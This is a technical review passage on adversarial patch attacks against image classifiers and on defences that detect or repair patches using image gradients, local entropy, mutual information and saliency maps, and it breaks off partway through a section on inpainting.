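# Detecting local distortion attacks on image classifiers from gradients and saliency maps

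## Local distortions, image gradients and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "banana" or "toaster". Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks. They pass the picture through a stack of layers, each a set of small filters, to compute a score for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Anyone who can compute how the scores change with the pixels can search for a change to the picture that produces a wrong label, often one chosen in advance. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

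The first adversarial examples altered every pixel by an amount too small to see. Later attacks changed only a small part of the image, adding a conspicuous pattern that an attacker can print and stick on an object. Such a pattern should also be easier to detect, so some detectors look for irregularities in the image's own gradients or in a saliency map, a heatmap of what drives the classifier's output.

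### The attack

Let $x$ be a clean image, meaning one that nobody has tampered with, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a mask $m$, which is 1 on the pixels of a small region and 0 everywhere else, and a pattern $d$. The classifier then receives

$$x' = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot d,$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the old picture survives untouched; where it is 1, the old picture has gone and the pattern stands in its place. A change of this sort, in one or a few small regions, is a local distortion. Most papers say "patch attack" or "localized attack", and call the pattern an adversarial patch when the attacker has optimised it to make the classifier err.

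*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) compares this formula with the older one, $x' = x + \delta$, in which the noise $\delta$ is applied to every pixel. In the older attack, no pixel may change by more than a small $\varepsilon$. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) gives 8/255 as an example, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale and hard to see. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a network that correctly labels 92.49% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset falls to zero accuracy under two strong attacks with that limit. A patch attacker can make visible changes, but only within a limited area.

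The rest of the threat model is fairly uniform. The attacker acts when the classifier is already in use and cannot change its weights or training data. A white-box attacker knows the whole network and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has no such access. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack aims for any wrong label.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, built the attack that gave the field its vocabulary. They wanted a universal patch, one that works on many different images. (An image-specific patch works only on the picture for which the attacker made it.) So they optimised the patch $p$ over many pictures at once:

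$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right].$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$, after a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size, and $\hat y$ is the label the attacker wants. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random pictures, locations and transformations, and each step of the optimisation adjusts the patch to raise that average. A patch that does well therefore does not depend on any particular background. In the best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch on the same table, it changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the optimised patch.

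A patch has to be larger to work universally. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that the Brown patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed in roughly 90% of the tested conditions, and about 35% if it is disguised as something innocuous. Those figures are for white-box attacks. When Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a commercial image recognition app, it had some effect, but only when it took up a significant fraction of the picture.

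Karmon and colleagues then studied how small a patch could be if it did not have to be printed. Their attack, LaVAN (for "localized and visible adversarial noise"), uses a patch of 42 by 42 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, just under 2% of the area, placed in a corner where it is unlikely to cover the main object. The optimisation raises the score of the target class and lowers that of the original class. When a patch was made for one image and one position, with pixel values allowed outside the legal range, roughly three attempts in four brought the target class to 90% confidence. Shifting such a patch by a single pixel restored the original label. Training over random images and positions removed this sensitivity. The resulting universal patches made the target class the top prediction in 74.1% of attempts on unseen images when pixel values stayed within the legal range, and in 89% when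 they were unrestricted, which is impossible in a real image. Baseball worked as a target on nearly all images and volcano on very few, perhaps because a baseball is recognisable from local detail and a volcano from its overall shape.

The two areas, 10% and 2%, are therefore not directly comparable. The Brown patch has to withstand rotation, rescaling and colour printing, while a LaVAN patch stays in a digital file at a fixed size. The size difference matters for detection because a method tuned to large patches may miss small ones. Brown and colleagues suggested that their patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. If so, saliency maps might help detect patches, but Karmon and colleagues measured the gradients and disagreed with that explanation.

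To work outside the laboratory, a printed patch has to survive the printer and the camera, as well as changes of viewpoint, distance and light (*AdvScene*, 2026). *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes stickers and posters as the most widely used means of attacking sign recognition, and adds that very few researchers had tested theirs on a real commercial vehicle system. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also lists attacks that use projected light and patterned clothing. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) use patches against models that describe pictures or answer questions about them, without access to the models' gradients. They blank out one tile of the picture at a time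 to find the tiles that most affect the model's answer, then fill those tiles with noise that they refine by repeated queries.

### Two things called "gradient"

The word "gradient" does double duty in this literature, and the two uses have almost nothing to do with each other.

The image gradient is how sharply pixel values change from one pixel to the next. For a grey picture, a common measure at row $i$ and column $j$ is

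$$\sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2}.$$

Computing the image gradient requires only the image. The gradient is large along edges and in fine texture, and close to zero in smooth areas such as a clear sky.

If $S_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ on image $x$, the input gradient is $\partial S_c/\partial x$. It has one value for each pixel (or for each colour channel of each pixel), which gives the rate at which the score changes with that pixel or channel.

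A row of five pixels is enough to show how an image gradient differs from a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) begins with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant: $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$. Its input gradient is the list of weights $w$. The example below uses $b = 0$, the weights shown, and a dark row with one bright pixel in the middle.

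| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Image gradient (change to the next pixel) | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | – |
| Input gradient (weight) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The image gradient is nonzero only around pixel 3, which has no effect on the score. The input gradient is largest at pixel 1, where the surrounding pixels all have the same value. The image gradient depends on the picture and the weights depend on the classifier, so either can change without the other.

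The original row's score is 3 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. An attacker who can shift every pixel by 8/255, about 0.03, can raise the score to about 0.53 by increasing pixel 1 and decreasing pixel 5. An attacker who can replace only pixel 1 can set it to 1 and raise the score to 2.8. This replacement adds a jump of 0.8 between pixels 1 and 2 to the image gradient. It doesn't change the input gradient, because the classifier is linear and its weights stay the same. Pixel 1 already had the largest weight before the attack. In a deep network, which is not linear, the input gradient does change with the image, but it still measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and sensitivity alone is not evidence of tampering.

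### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap of how much each part of an image influences the classifier's output. There are many ways to compute one, but four matter most for finding patches.

The plainest comes from Simonyan and colleagues. In the neighbourhood of a given picture $x_0$, they approximate the deep network by a linear classifier whose weights $w$ are the input gradient at $x_0$. To get the map, one runs the picture forward through the network, picks a class, and carries the derivative of its score backward, layer by layer, to the pixels. This backward pass is called backpropagation. Each pixel then receives the largest absolute value among its colour channels:

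$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|.$$

A high value marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot.

These maps look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed bright pixels scattered apparently at random, and suggested that the derivative fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. They moved in small steps from one image to another that looked identical to a human. Along the way, the derivative for a single pixel varied widely, although the network's label stayed correct. They also observed that a few pixels tend to have far higher gradients than average, so high that without a cap the rest of the heatmap can come out almost black. Both effects appeared in ordinary photographs, which matters to anyone who wants to treat an irregular map as a sign of attack.

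Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is an average. One makes $n$ copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a plain map $M_c$ for every copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Setting $\sigma$ to between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values gave good results. The maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies, so the method needs about fifty backward passes instead of one. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because there is no correct map to compare them with.

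Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, altered the backward pass instead. Their change concerns the ReLU, a step inside the network that lets positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Let $f$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and $R$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on whenever $f$ is positive. Guided backpropagation, their variant, requires $R$ to be positive as well:

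$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf 1(f>0)\;\mathbf 1(R>0)\;R.$$

Suppose three neighbouring units have $f = (2, -1, 3)$ and $R = (0.5, 0.4, -0.7)$. Ordinary backpropagation yields $(0.5, 0, -0.7)$, and guided backpropagation yields $(0.5, 0, 0)$. At each layer, guided backpropagation removes every signal that would count against the chosen output. The final map is crisp, but it is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

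Crisp maps can mislead. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) made guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" from one photograph of both animals, and the two maps were nearly identical. A map that barely changes with the label can't show why the classifier chose that label. Subramanya and colleagues cite sanity checks in which some saliency methods produced maps that did not depend on the model at all.

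Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues proposed, does separate the classes, at the cost of detail. It stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer. Such a layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, which are coarse grids of numbers, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. One takes the derivative of the class score $S_c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map, and averages over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a single weight for it:

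$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Then one adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets whatever is negative to zero:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The heatmap is this result enlarged to the size of the picture. In the VGG-16 network, the grid is 14 by 14, so a distortion the size of LaVAN's (2% of the picture) covers about four of the 196 cells.

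Selvaraju and colleagues located objects from a heatmap by keeping everything above 15% of the maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected region. Many detectors include a similar thresholding step. The boxes were wrong for 56.51% of untampered test photographs, including the 30.38% that the network misclassified, compared with 61.12% for boxes drawn from plain input gradients. The method therefore locates objects only roughly, even without an attack.

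### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector typically computes a number for each picture and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked images that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. *RAID* (2020) defines the same quantities as the true-positive and false-positive rate:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

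$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of attacked images that the detector caught and missed, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of clean images that it flagged and passed. Loosening the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second for every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one.

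Accuracy alone doesn't show the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) notes that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a clean image, but useless if it catches attacks only by flagging many clean images too. The paper recommends reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. Even that rate can be too high when attacks are rare. If one picture in 10,000 carries a patch and the detector catches 95% of those, a million pictures will produce 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

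Detection rates also depend on which attacks are counted. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) call an attack on a classifier effective if the resulting label is wrong, and always specify whether a result covers effective attacks, failed ones or both. Some detectors raise an alarm only if covering the suspicious region changes the label, so they will tend to miss a patch that never changed the label.

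In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against both it and the classifier. If the defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as a hard threshold, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). A detection rate measured against an attacker who does not know the defence is at best an upper limit on the rate against one who does.

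Clean accuracy is the share of untampered images that the classifier and defence together handle correctly. In *A Few Large Shifts*, adding a detector with a 5% false alarm rate lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 92.49% to 88.70%. Allowing a higher false alarm rate let the detector catch more attacks but lowered clean accuracy further.

### Flagging, locating and repairing

A method called a "detector" may only flag an image as suspicious, or it may also locate the distortion or try to undo the damage so that the classifier gets the right answer. Sharma and colleagues reserve "patch detection" for establishing that a patch is present and where it is, and "patch defence" for cancelling its effect. Others use the terms more loosely, and much of the work on finding patches is about repair. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*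 (2026) describes a prevailing approach in which the defender locates the patch, then masks the area or fills it in before the image reaches the classifier. One of the paper's examples is Local Gradients Smoothing, which uses the image gradient to identify suspicious regions.

Methods that repair pictures and methods that only flag them are measured differently. A method that repairs every picture it receives never raises an alarm, so it has no false alarm rate. Its errors lower accuracy on clean pictures, when it blurs or blanks a part the classifier needed, and its successes are correct labels on attacked pictures. A method that only flags pictures has a detection rate, but it gives no label for the pictures it stops, so someone has to discard or inspect them. A repair method can be converted into a detector, but not the reverse. To compare repair methods with their own detector, Byrd Victorica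 and colleagues ran the classifier before and after the repair and counted a change of label as an alarm.

Whatever its task, the method needs a standard for what is normal. *IPG* (2025) lists the usual assumptions about patches: they add high-frequency detail (rapid changes from pixel to pixel) in one region, they typically do not overlap the salient objects, and they appear in the saliency map as a dense cluster. Each assumption also implies that images without patches seldom contain anything similar. But a clean photograph of a newspaper on a lawn also has concentrated fine detail. For each detector, we should therefore ask what its designers assumed a clean image looks like.

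## Local Gradients Smoothing: sharp changes between neighbouring pixels

In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) observe that two attacks, LaVAN and the patch of Brown and colleagues, fill a small region with pixels that differ abruptly from their neighbours, so the region stands out in a map of the image gradient. Their method, LGS, computes that map, finds the places where sharp changes are dense, and darkens the sharp pixels there before the picture reaches the classifier. LGS repairs pictures but does not flag them, and it needs only the picture, without training or access to the classifier.

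### The algorithm

LGS first computes the magnitude of the image gradient, $\|\nabla x\|$, at every pixel. It then rescales these magnitudes so that they run from 0 to 1:

$$g(x) = \frac{\|\nabla x\| - \|\nabla x\|_{\min}}{\|\nabla x\|_{\max} - \|\nabla x\|_{\min}}.$$

The minimum and maximum come from the picture itself, so its flattest pixel gets 0 and its sharpest gets 1.

Next, LGS divides the map of $g$ into windows of 15 by 15 pixels. Adjacent windows overlap by 5 pixels, so a new one starts every ten pixels. If the mean of $g$ in a window is no higher than 0.1, LGS sets $g$ to zero throughout that window. Naseer and colleagues added this step because treating the whole picture destroyed too much of its structure and lowered accuracy on clean images. Finally, LGS multiplies every pixel by a factor that depends on what remains of the map, $\bar g$:

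$$T(x) = x \odot (1 - \lambda\,\bar g).$$

The smoothing factor $\lambda$ sets how strongly LGS repairs the image, and LGS caps $\lambda \bar g$ at 1 so that no pixel value goes below zero.

With $\lambda = 2.3$, the strongest setting in the tests, LGS multiplies a pixel with $g = 0.4$ in a window over the threshold by 1 − 2.3 × 0.4 = 0.08. A pixel with a value of 200 out of 255 falls to 16, which is nearly black. A neighbour with a value of 100 and the same $g$ falls to 8, so the difference between them shrinks from 100 levels to 8. LGS smooths the image in this sense, by darkening pixels rather than averaging neighbours as a blur would. At this setting, any pixel in such a window with $g$ above about 0.43 becomes zero.

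Grass with a lot of fine detail might have $g = 0.12$. If its window is over the threshold, LGS reduces a pixel value of 200 to about 145. The result still looks like grass, but LGS has dimmed an untampered part of the picture.

Averaging over a window protects isolated edges. A straight edge one pixel wide takes up 15 of the 225 pixels in a window it crosses. Even if $g$ is 1 along the edge and 0 everywhere else, the mean is only 0.067, and LGS leaves the window unchanged. Two such edges, such as the sides of a fence post, bring the mean to 0.133, and LGS turns both black. LGS therefore suppresses areas where sharp changes are densely packed, which include gravel and small print as well as adversarial patches.

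### The effect of the picture's own maximum

Because of the rescaling, $g$ measures sharpness relative to the sharpest pixel in the same picture. In a clean picture, that pixel lies on a natural edge and gets the value 1 however faint the edge is.

For example, a lawn's neighbouring pixels might differ by 12 levels in a picture whose flattest pixel has a gradient of zero. If the picture also shows a white goalpost against a dark hedge, with a jump of 200 levels, the lawn has $g = 0.06$ and stays under the threshold. If the goalpost is cropped out and the sharpest remaining edge is a jump of 80 levels, the same lawn has $g = 0.15$, and LGS removes about a third of its brightness.

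Most photographs contain a few strong edges, which limits how much LGS damages them. In *Weighted Mean Curvature*, Gong and Goksel (2019) measured the gradients in 500 natural images and found that 92.2% were 30 or less, on a scale that runs to 255. A small number were much larger. Dividing by the maximum therefore brings most gradients in an ordinary photograph close to zero. A hazy photograph has no such large gradients, so LGS may dim much of it.

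An adversarial patch changes the scale again, because its jumps are often the largest in the picture and $g$ then falls everywhere else. LGS would therefore smooth the background less in the attacked picture than in the clean one, which may partly explain why accuracy on the two is so similar in the tests.

### Results on ImageNet

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on Inception v3, a convolutional network, using the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they optimised a LaVAN patch for up to 1,000 steps to make the network choose a random wrong class. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier but did not account for LGS. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, with two ordinary image-processing methods for comparison.

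| Processing before the classifier | Clean | 42×42 patch (2% of area) | 52×52 patch (3%) | 60×60 patch (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61 | 11.00 | 2.79 | 0.78 |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05 | 70.90 | 69.84 | 69.37 |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.72 | 67.68 | 64.13 | 55.67 |
| Median filter | 70.59 | 63.90 | 62.15 | 59.81 |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.04 | 45.00 | 33.72 | 22.04 |

With $\lambda = 2.3$, LGS lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4.56 percentage points and made the attack almost harmless. A weaker setting lowered clean accuracy less but failed to stop more of the larger patches.

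The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, does surprisingly well even though it isn't designed to locate the patch. One reason may be that these patches were fragile. Naseer and colleagues optimised each one for a single picture and position, and Karmon and colleagues found that shifting such a patch by even one pixel can disable it. Almost any other disturbance might do the same. The LaVAN results are therefore good evidence that LGS disrupts patches, but weaker evidence that it locates them.

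The Brown patch is a harder test because its makers optimised it to survive changes of position and size. Naseer and colleagues prepared 1,000 pictures, each with a 95-by-95-pixel patch covering about 10% of the area, that the network had labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. LGS restored the correct label in 90.5% of them and the median filter in 49.1%, so the advantage of local repair is much clearer here. But 90.5% is well above the network's 75.61% accuracy on untouched photographs, so these pictures must have been easier than average, and the figure can't be compared directly with those in the table.

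The position of the patches also favoured the defence. In the LaVAN tests, they lay at random points along the border of the picture, where LGS can blacken a region with little harm to classification because the whole object remains visible. Blackening a sticker on a road sign, however, removes part of the object that the classifier has to recognise. These figures also do not apply to an attacker who optimises against LGS as well. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports far lower accuracy against such an attacker.

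### Are distortions sharper than clean content?

LGS assumes that a distortion has sharper changes between neighbouring pixels than the clean content around it. It also assumes that sharp regions matter little for recognition, so darkening a few clean ones does little harm. Naseer and colleagues state explicitly that such regions "do not provide significant information for final classification".

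The first assumption is well supported when the attacker simply lets the optimisation run. *Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) tracked a Brown patch as it developed from a uniform square. The variety of its pixel values soon rose above the average for natural images and came close to that of random noise. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) used edge detection to locate real-world patches, reasoning that patches are full of edges and detail. They reached an intersection over union (IoU) of over 88% on pictures that contained patches. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area that the two cover together. It doesn't measure how often the method would mark something in a clean picture.

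However, a patch can work without such sharp changes. In *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing* (2022), Cheng and Wang trained a patch to produce the label "baseball", starting the optimisation from a picture similar to the target class instead of from random noise. The finished patch had far fewer sharp changes and reached a lower loss, meaning that it met the attacker's objective better. Much of the sharpness that LGS depends on therefore seems to come from the starting point, which an attacker can change without weakening the patch. Patches made of natural textures can also get past LGS. In *PatchAttack* (2020), they still produced the attacker's label 97.5% of the time with LGS in place, though they covered 13.25% of the picture on average.

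Even a sharp patch can remain after smoothing. *Beyond Crash* (2026) applied a version of LGS to the camera images of a driving model, and afterwards the gradients in the patch region were still 10.3 times those of the background.

### Does sharp detail matter little for recognition?

The evidence on the second assumption is mixed, partly because "sharp detail" covers both fine texture and the edges that give objects their shape.

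*Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) reports that convolutional networks use high-frequency components much less than low and middle ones, which favours LGS. But in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues removed everything except the high frequencies from ImageNet pictures, leaving detail that people can barely see. Networks trained and tested on these filtered pictures still labelled more than 50% of them correctly, so fine detail carries information about the class. A network trained on ordinary photographs may rely on that detail much less, because it can also learn from the lower frequencies.

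Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested that reliance by removing one kind of information at a time. They suppressed texture with a filter that evens out fine variation but largely preserves edges. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept about 80% of its original accuracy, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 92.5%. When they instead disrupted local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the tiles, ResNet-50 kept only 28%.

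A classifier can do without most fine texture, such as grass, so LGS does little harm by darkening it. But the classifier depends heavily on the local shape of parts such as an eye or a wheel, and edges define those parts. LGS cannot distinguish these edges from texture, so if several strong edges fall within one window, it darkens them just as it would darken noise.

Burgert and colleagues found that suppressing texture in aerial and satellite images substantially reduced accuracy on all five datasets they tested, perhaps because many of the classes, such as fields or residential areas, are defined by their texture. A defence that suppresses dense detail is therefore poorly suited to such images, even when nobody attacks them.

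The drop in accuracy on clean pictures also varies with the classifier. Cheng and Wang ran their own version of the tests with $\lambda = 2.3$ and measured a drop of 1.04 points for Inception v3 but 3.60 points for VGG16, an older network. VGG16 needed $\lambda = 3.5$ for a good defence, which increased its drop to 7.96 points.

### Adding a saliency map

Cheng and Wang wanted to leave sharp but clean content unchanged. They reasoned that after a successful attack, the patch should be both sharp and influential, so they combined the image gradient with a saliency map. The map is the input gradient of a loss over the classifier's top five classes, because the target class does not always dominate the output.

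Their first variant, Saliency-map-based Local Gradients Smoothing (SLGS), turns the saliency map into a mask. Pixels above the map's mean become 1 and the rest 0. Two rounds of erosion, which strip away isolated pixels, and three of dilation, which fill gaps and thicken what is left, produce a cleaner mask $D$. The repair is then

$$T(x) = x \odot (1 - \lambda\,D(x) \odot g(x)),$$

so a pixel darkens only if it is sharp and lies in an influential region. The second variant, Weighted Local Gradients Smoothing (WLGS), skips the mask. It rescales the saliency map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies $g$ by it.

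Both variants allow a clean picture to have sharp regions and influential regions, as long as the two seldom overlap. But they overlap on many objects, such as a leopard, whose spots are sharp and may well be what identifies the animal.

The tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs enlarged to 400 by 400 pixels, always with the patch near the top right corner. On VGG16 with $\lambda = 3.5$, accuracy on clean pictures was 72.24% without any defence, 64.28% with LGS and 68.20% with SLGS, so SLGS avoided about half of the loss caused by LGS. Under attack by a LaVAN patch of 42 by 42 pixels, accuracy was 66.50% with SLGS and 62.32% with LGS. On Inception v3 with $\lambda = 2.3$, the two methods were within a quarter of a percentage point of each other on the same comparisons, because LGS did so little harm to that network that SLGS had little to improve.

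WLGS was less reliable than LGS. Against a Brown patch covering 5% of the picture, VGG16 had 24.02% accuracy with WLGS and 60.88% with LGS. Cheng and Wang link this to the size of the patch. The rescaling probably contributes too. Smilkov and colleagues had noticed that a few pixels in an input gradient tend to have far larger values than the others, so dividing by the largest value gives most of the patch a weight near zero and leaves it largely unrepaired.

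Using saliency also means that the classifier has to process every picture twice, with a backward pass in between, and that the defence is no longer independent of the model. Cheng and Wang add that saliency helps less when the patch affects the classifier only weakly, because the patch then leaves a less distinct mark on the saliency map.

### Jedi: local entropy

Tarchoun and colleagues returned to methods that use only the picture, but replaced the gradient with entropy. Their defence, Jedi, slides a window across the picture and computes the Shannon entropy of the pixel values inside it:

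$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the window's pixels that have value $i$. With 256 possible values, $H$ runs from 0 bits for a uniform window to 8 bits for one in which every value is equally common.

Entropy depends on how often each pixel value occurs, not on how the pixels are arranged. In a window of 16 by 16 pixels, a chessboard of single black and white pixels has the largest possible jumps but only two values, so its entropy is 1 bit. A smooth sweep from dark to light that uses each of the 256 shades once has an entropy of 8 bits, although most neighbouring pixels differ very little. LGS would respond to the chessboard and Jedi to the sweep. Adversarial patches usually have both sharp jumps and high entropy, so either measure can detect them.

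In a preliminary comparison, Tarchoun and colleagues cut squares of 50 by 50 pixels from natural images and from patches. The mean entropy of the patches was at least about 30% higher than that of the natural images. The two distributions still overlapped slightly, because natural scenes range from very low entropy, as in a clear sky, to very high entropy, as in a forest.

For this reason, Jedi adjusts its threshold to the picture:

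$$\text{threshold} = \mu_{\text{clean}} + (w_{\text{tolerance}} + w_{\text{image}})\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}.$$

The mean $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ come from a reference set of clean images. The defender sets $w_{\text{tolerance}}$ according to how much risk they accept, and $w_{\text{image}}$ depends on the entropy of the current image. If clean windows average 4.5 bits with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the weights add up to 1.5, any window above 5.7 bits is suspicious.

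The area that passes the threshold is often incomplete or contains stray fragments of clean content. Jedi deletes the scattered fragments, on the assumption that high entropy in a clean picture mostly follows edges rather than forming compact blocks. An autoencoder, a small neural network trained on masks of typical patch shapes and positions, then completes the outline. Finally, Jedi fills in the region from its surroundings, working inwards from the boundary. Jedi therefore treats a picture as normal if its local entropy resembles that of the reference set and any areas of unusually high entropy are scattered. A clean picture of a dense hedge, or of a poster on a bare wall, could fail both conditions.

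Jedi locates patches more often than LGS does. Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as located if the IoU exceeded 0.5. On ImageNet, Jedi located 87.20% of LaVAN patches and LGS located 44.50%. On Pascal VOC, another photograph collection, they located 90.71% and 34.30% of Brown patches, respectively. These results reinforce the suspicion that LGS can restore a label without locating the patch very precisely.

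On ImageNet, the Brown patch reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 74.10% to 39.26%, and Jedi restored it to 64.34%. This attack was much weaker than those in the LGS tests, which reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 11% or less. On Pascal VOC, the patch reduced accuracy from 72.17% to 26.94%, and Jedi restored it to 66.40%. Tarchoun and colleagues also report "lost predictions", cases in which the patch failed but Jedi made a correct prediction wrong. The rate on ImageNet was 2.77%. Every picture included in that rate carried a patch, so it is not a false alarm rate.

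On the INRIA dataset, however, LGS was better than Jedi at locating patches generated to look like natural images and aimed at a person detector (73.11% against 38.80%). Tarchoun and colleagues, who made the comparison, still found that Jedi repaired more of the damage from these patches. They suspect that any effective patch needs high entropy, since a patch with its entropy capped low enough to evade Jedi lost most of its effect, but they say the idea still lacks a theoretical proof.

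### PatchBlock: outliers within one picture

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed for cars, cameras and other devices with little computing power. It runs on the CPU while the classifier uses the GPU.

PatchBlock cuts the picture into overlapping chunks of about 50 pixels across. For each chunk $P$ and its neighbours $N$, it computes their mutual information, a measure of how much the pixel values in one reveal about those in the other:

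$$I(P;N) = \sum_{p,n} \Pr(p,n)\,\log\frac{\Pr(p,n)}{\Pr(p)\Pr(n)}.$$

The value is zero if the two are statistically independent. Neighbouring parts of a natural scene tend to be related. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high values where a chunk overlapped a patch.

PatchBlock then looks for outliers with an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that repeatedly split the chunks into two groups. An unusual chunk ends up alone after few splits, while a typical one takes many. The standard version splits at random, but PatchBlock saves time by choosing splits that separate the groups well. It then uses singular value decomposition to simplify the chunks with the highest anomaly scores, about 1% of the total. This breaks each chunk into a sum of simple patterns, ranked by importance. PatchBlock keeps enough of the top patterns to preserve 85% to 90% of the variation and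 discards the rest.

This approach compares each part of a picture with the rest of it, so it needs no reference set. But it has a problem similar to the one the maximum causes in LGS, because every picture has a most unusual 1%, whether or not anyone has attacked it. For example, the bird is the outlier in a photograph of a small bird against an empty sky.

Against the Brown patch on ImageNet, PatchBlock raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 3.0% to 68.65%, compared with 79.45% on clean pictures without any defence. For a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, accuracy rose from zero to 77.90%, compared with 83.85% on clean pictures. The PatchBlock paper measured 53.86% for LGS on ResNet-50, far below the 90.5% that Naseer and colleagues reported for the same type of attack on another network and a selected set of pictures. PatchBlock's lead over the most similar defences is small,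 since an earlier one based on dimensionality reduction reached 66.2%. Its speed is a clearer advantage, as it takes 0.317 seconds per picture and Jedi takes 1.133.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean pictures as minimal, but their tables give clean accuracy only for the classifier without PatchBlock. The tables therefore don't show how much accuracy falls when PatchBlock alters the most unusual part of every clean picture.

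## The Digital Watermarking defence: dense clusters in the saliency map

*On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) looks for the distortion in the classifier's response, whereas LGS, Jedi and PatchBlock look for it in the picture itself. A successful patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so Hayes expected the saliency map of an attacked picture to have a dense cluster where the patch is. The defence finds that cluster and blacks out the pixels it covers.

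Later papers call this defence Digital Watermarking, or DW, although it embeds no watermark. Hayes compared the attacker's patch to a watermark stamped on the image, which makes the defender's task similar to watermark removal. Hayes built defences for two versions of this task, which are taken from inpainting, the filling in of damaged parts of an image. The defender knows which pixels to replace in the non-blind version but has to find them first in the blind version.

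### Repairing a patch in a known place

The non-blind defence uses an inpainting method by Alexandru Telea, which Hayes chose for its speed. It starts at the edge of the patch and works inwards, estimating each missing pixel $u$ from the known pixels $v$ close to it:

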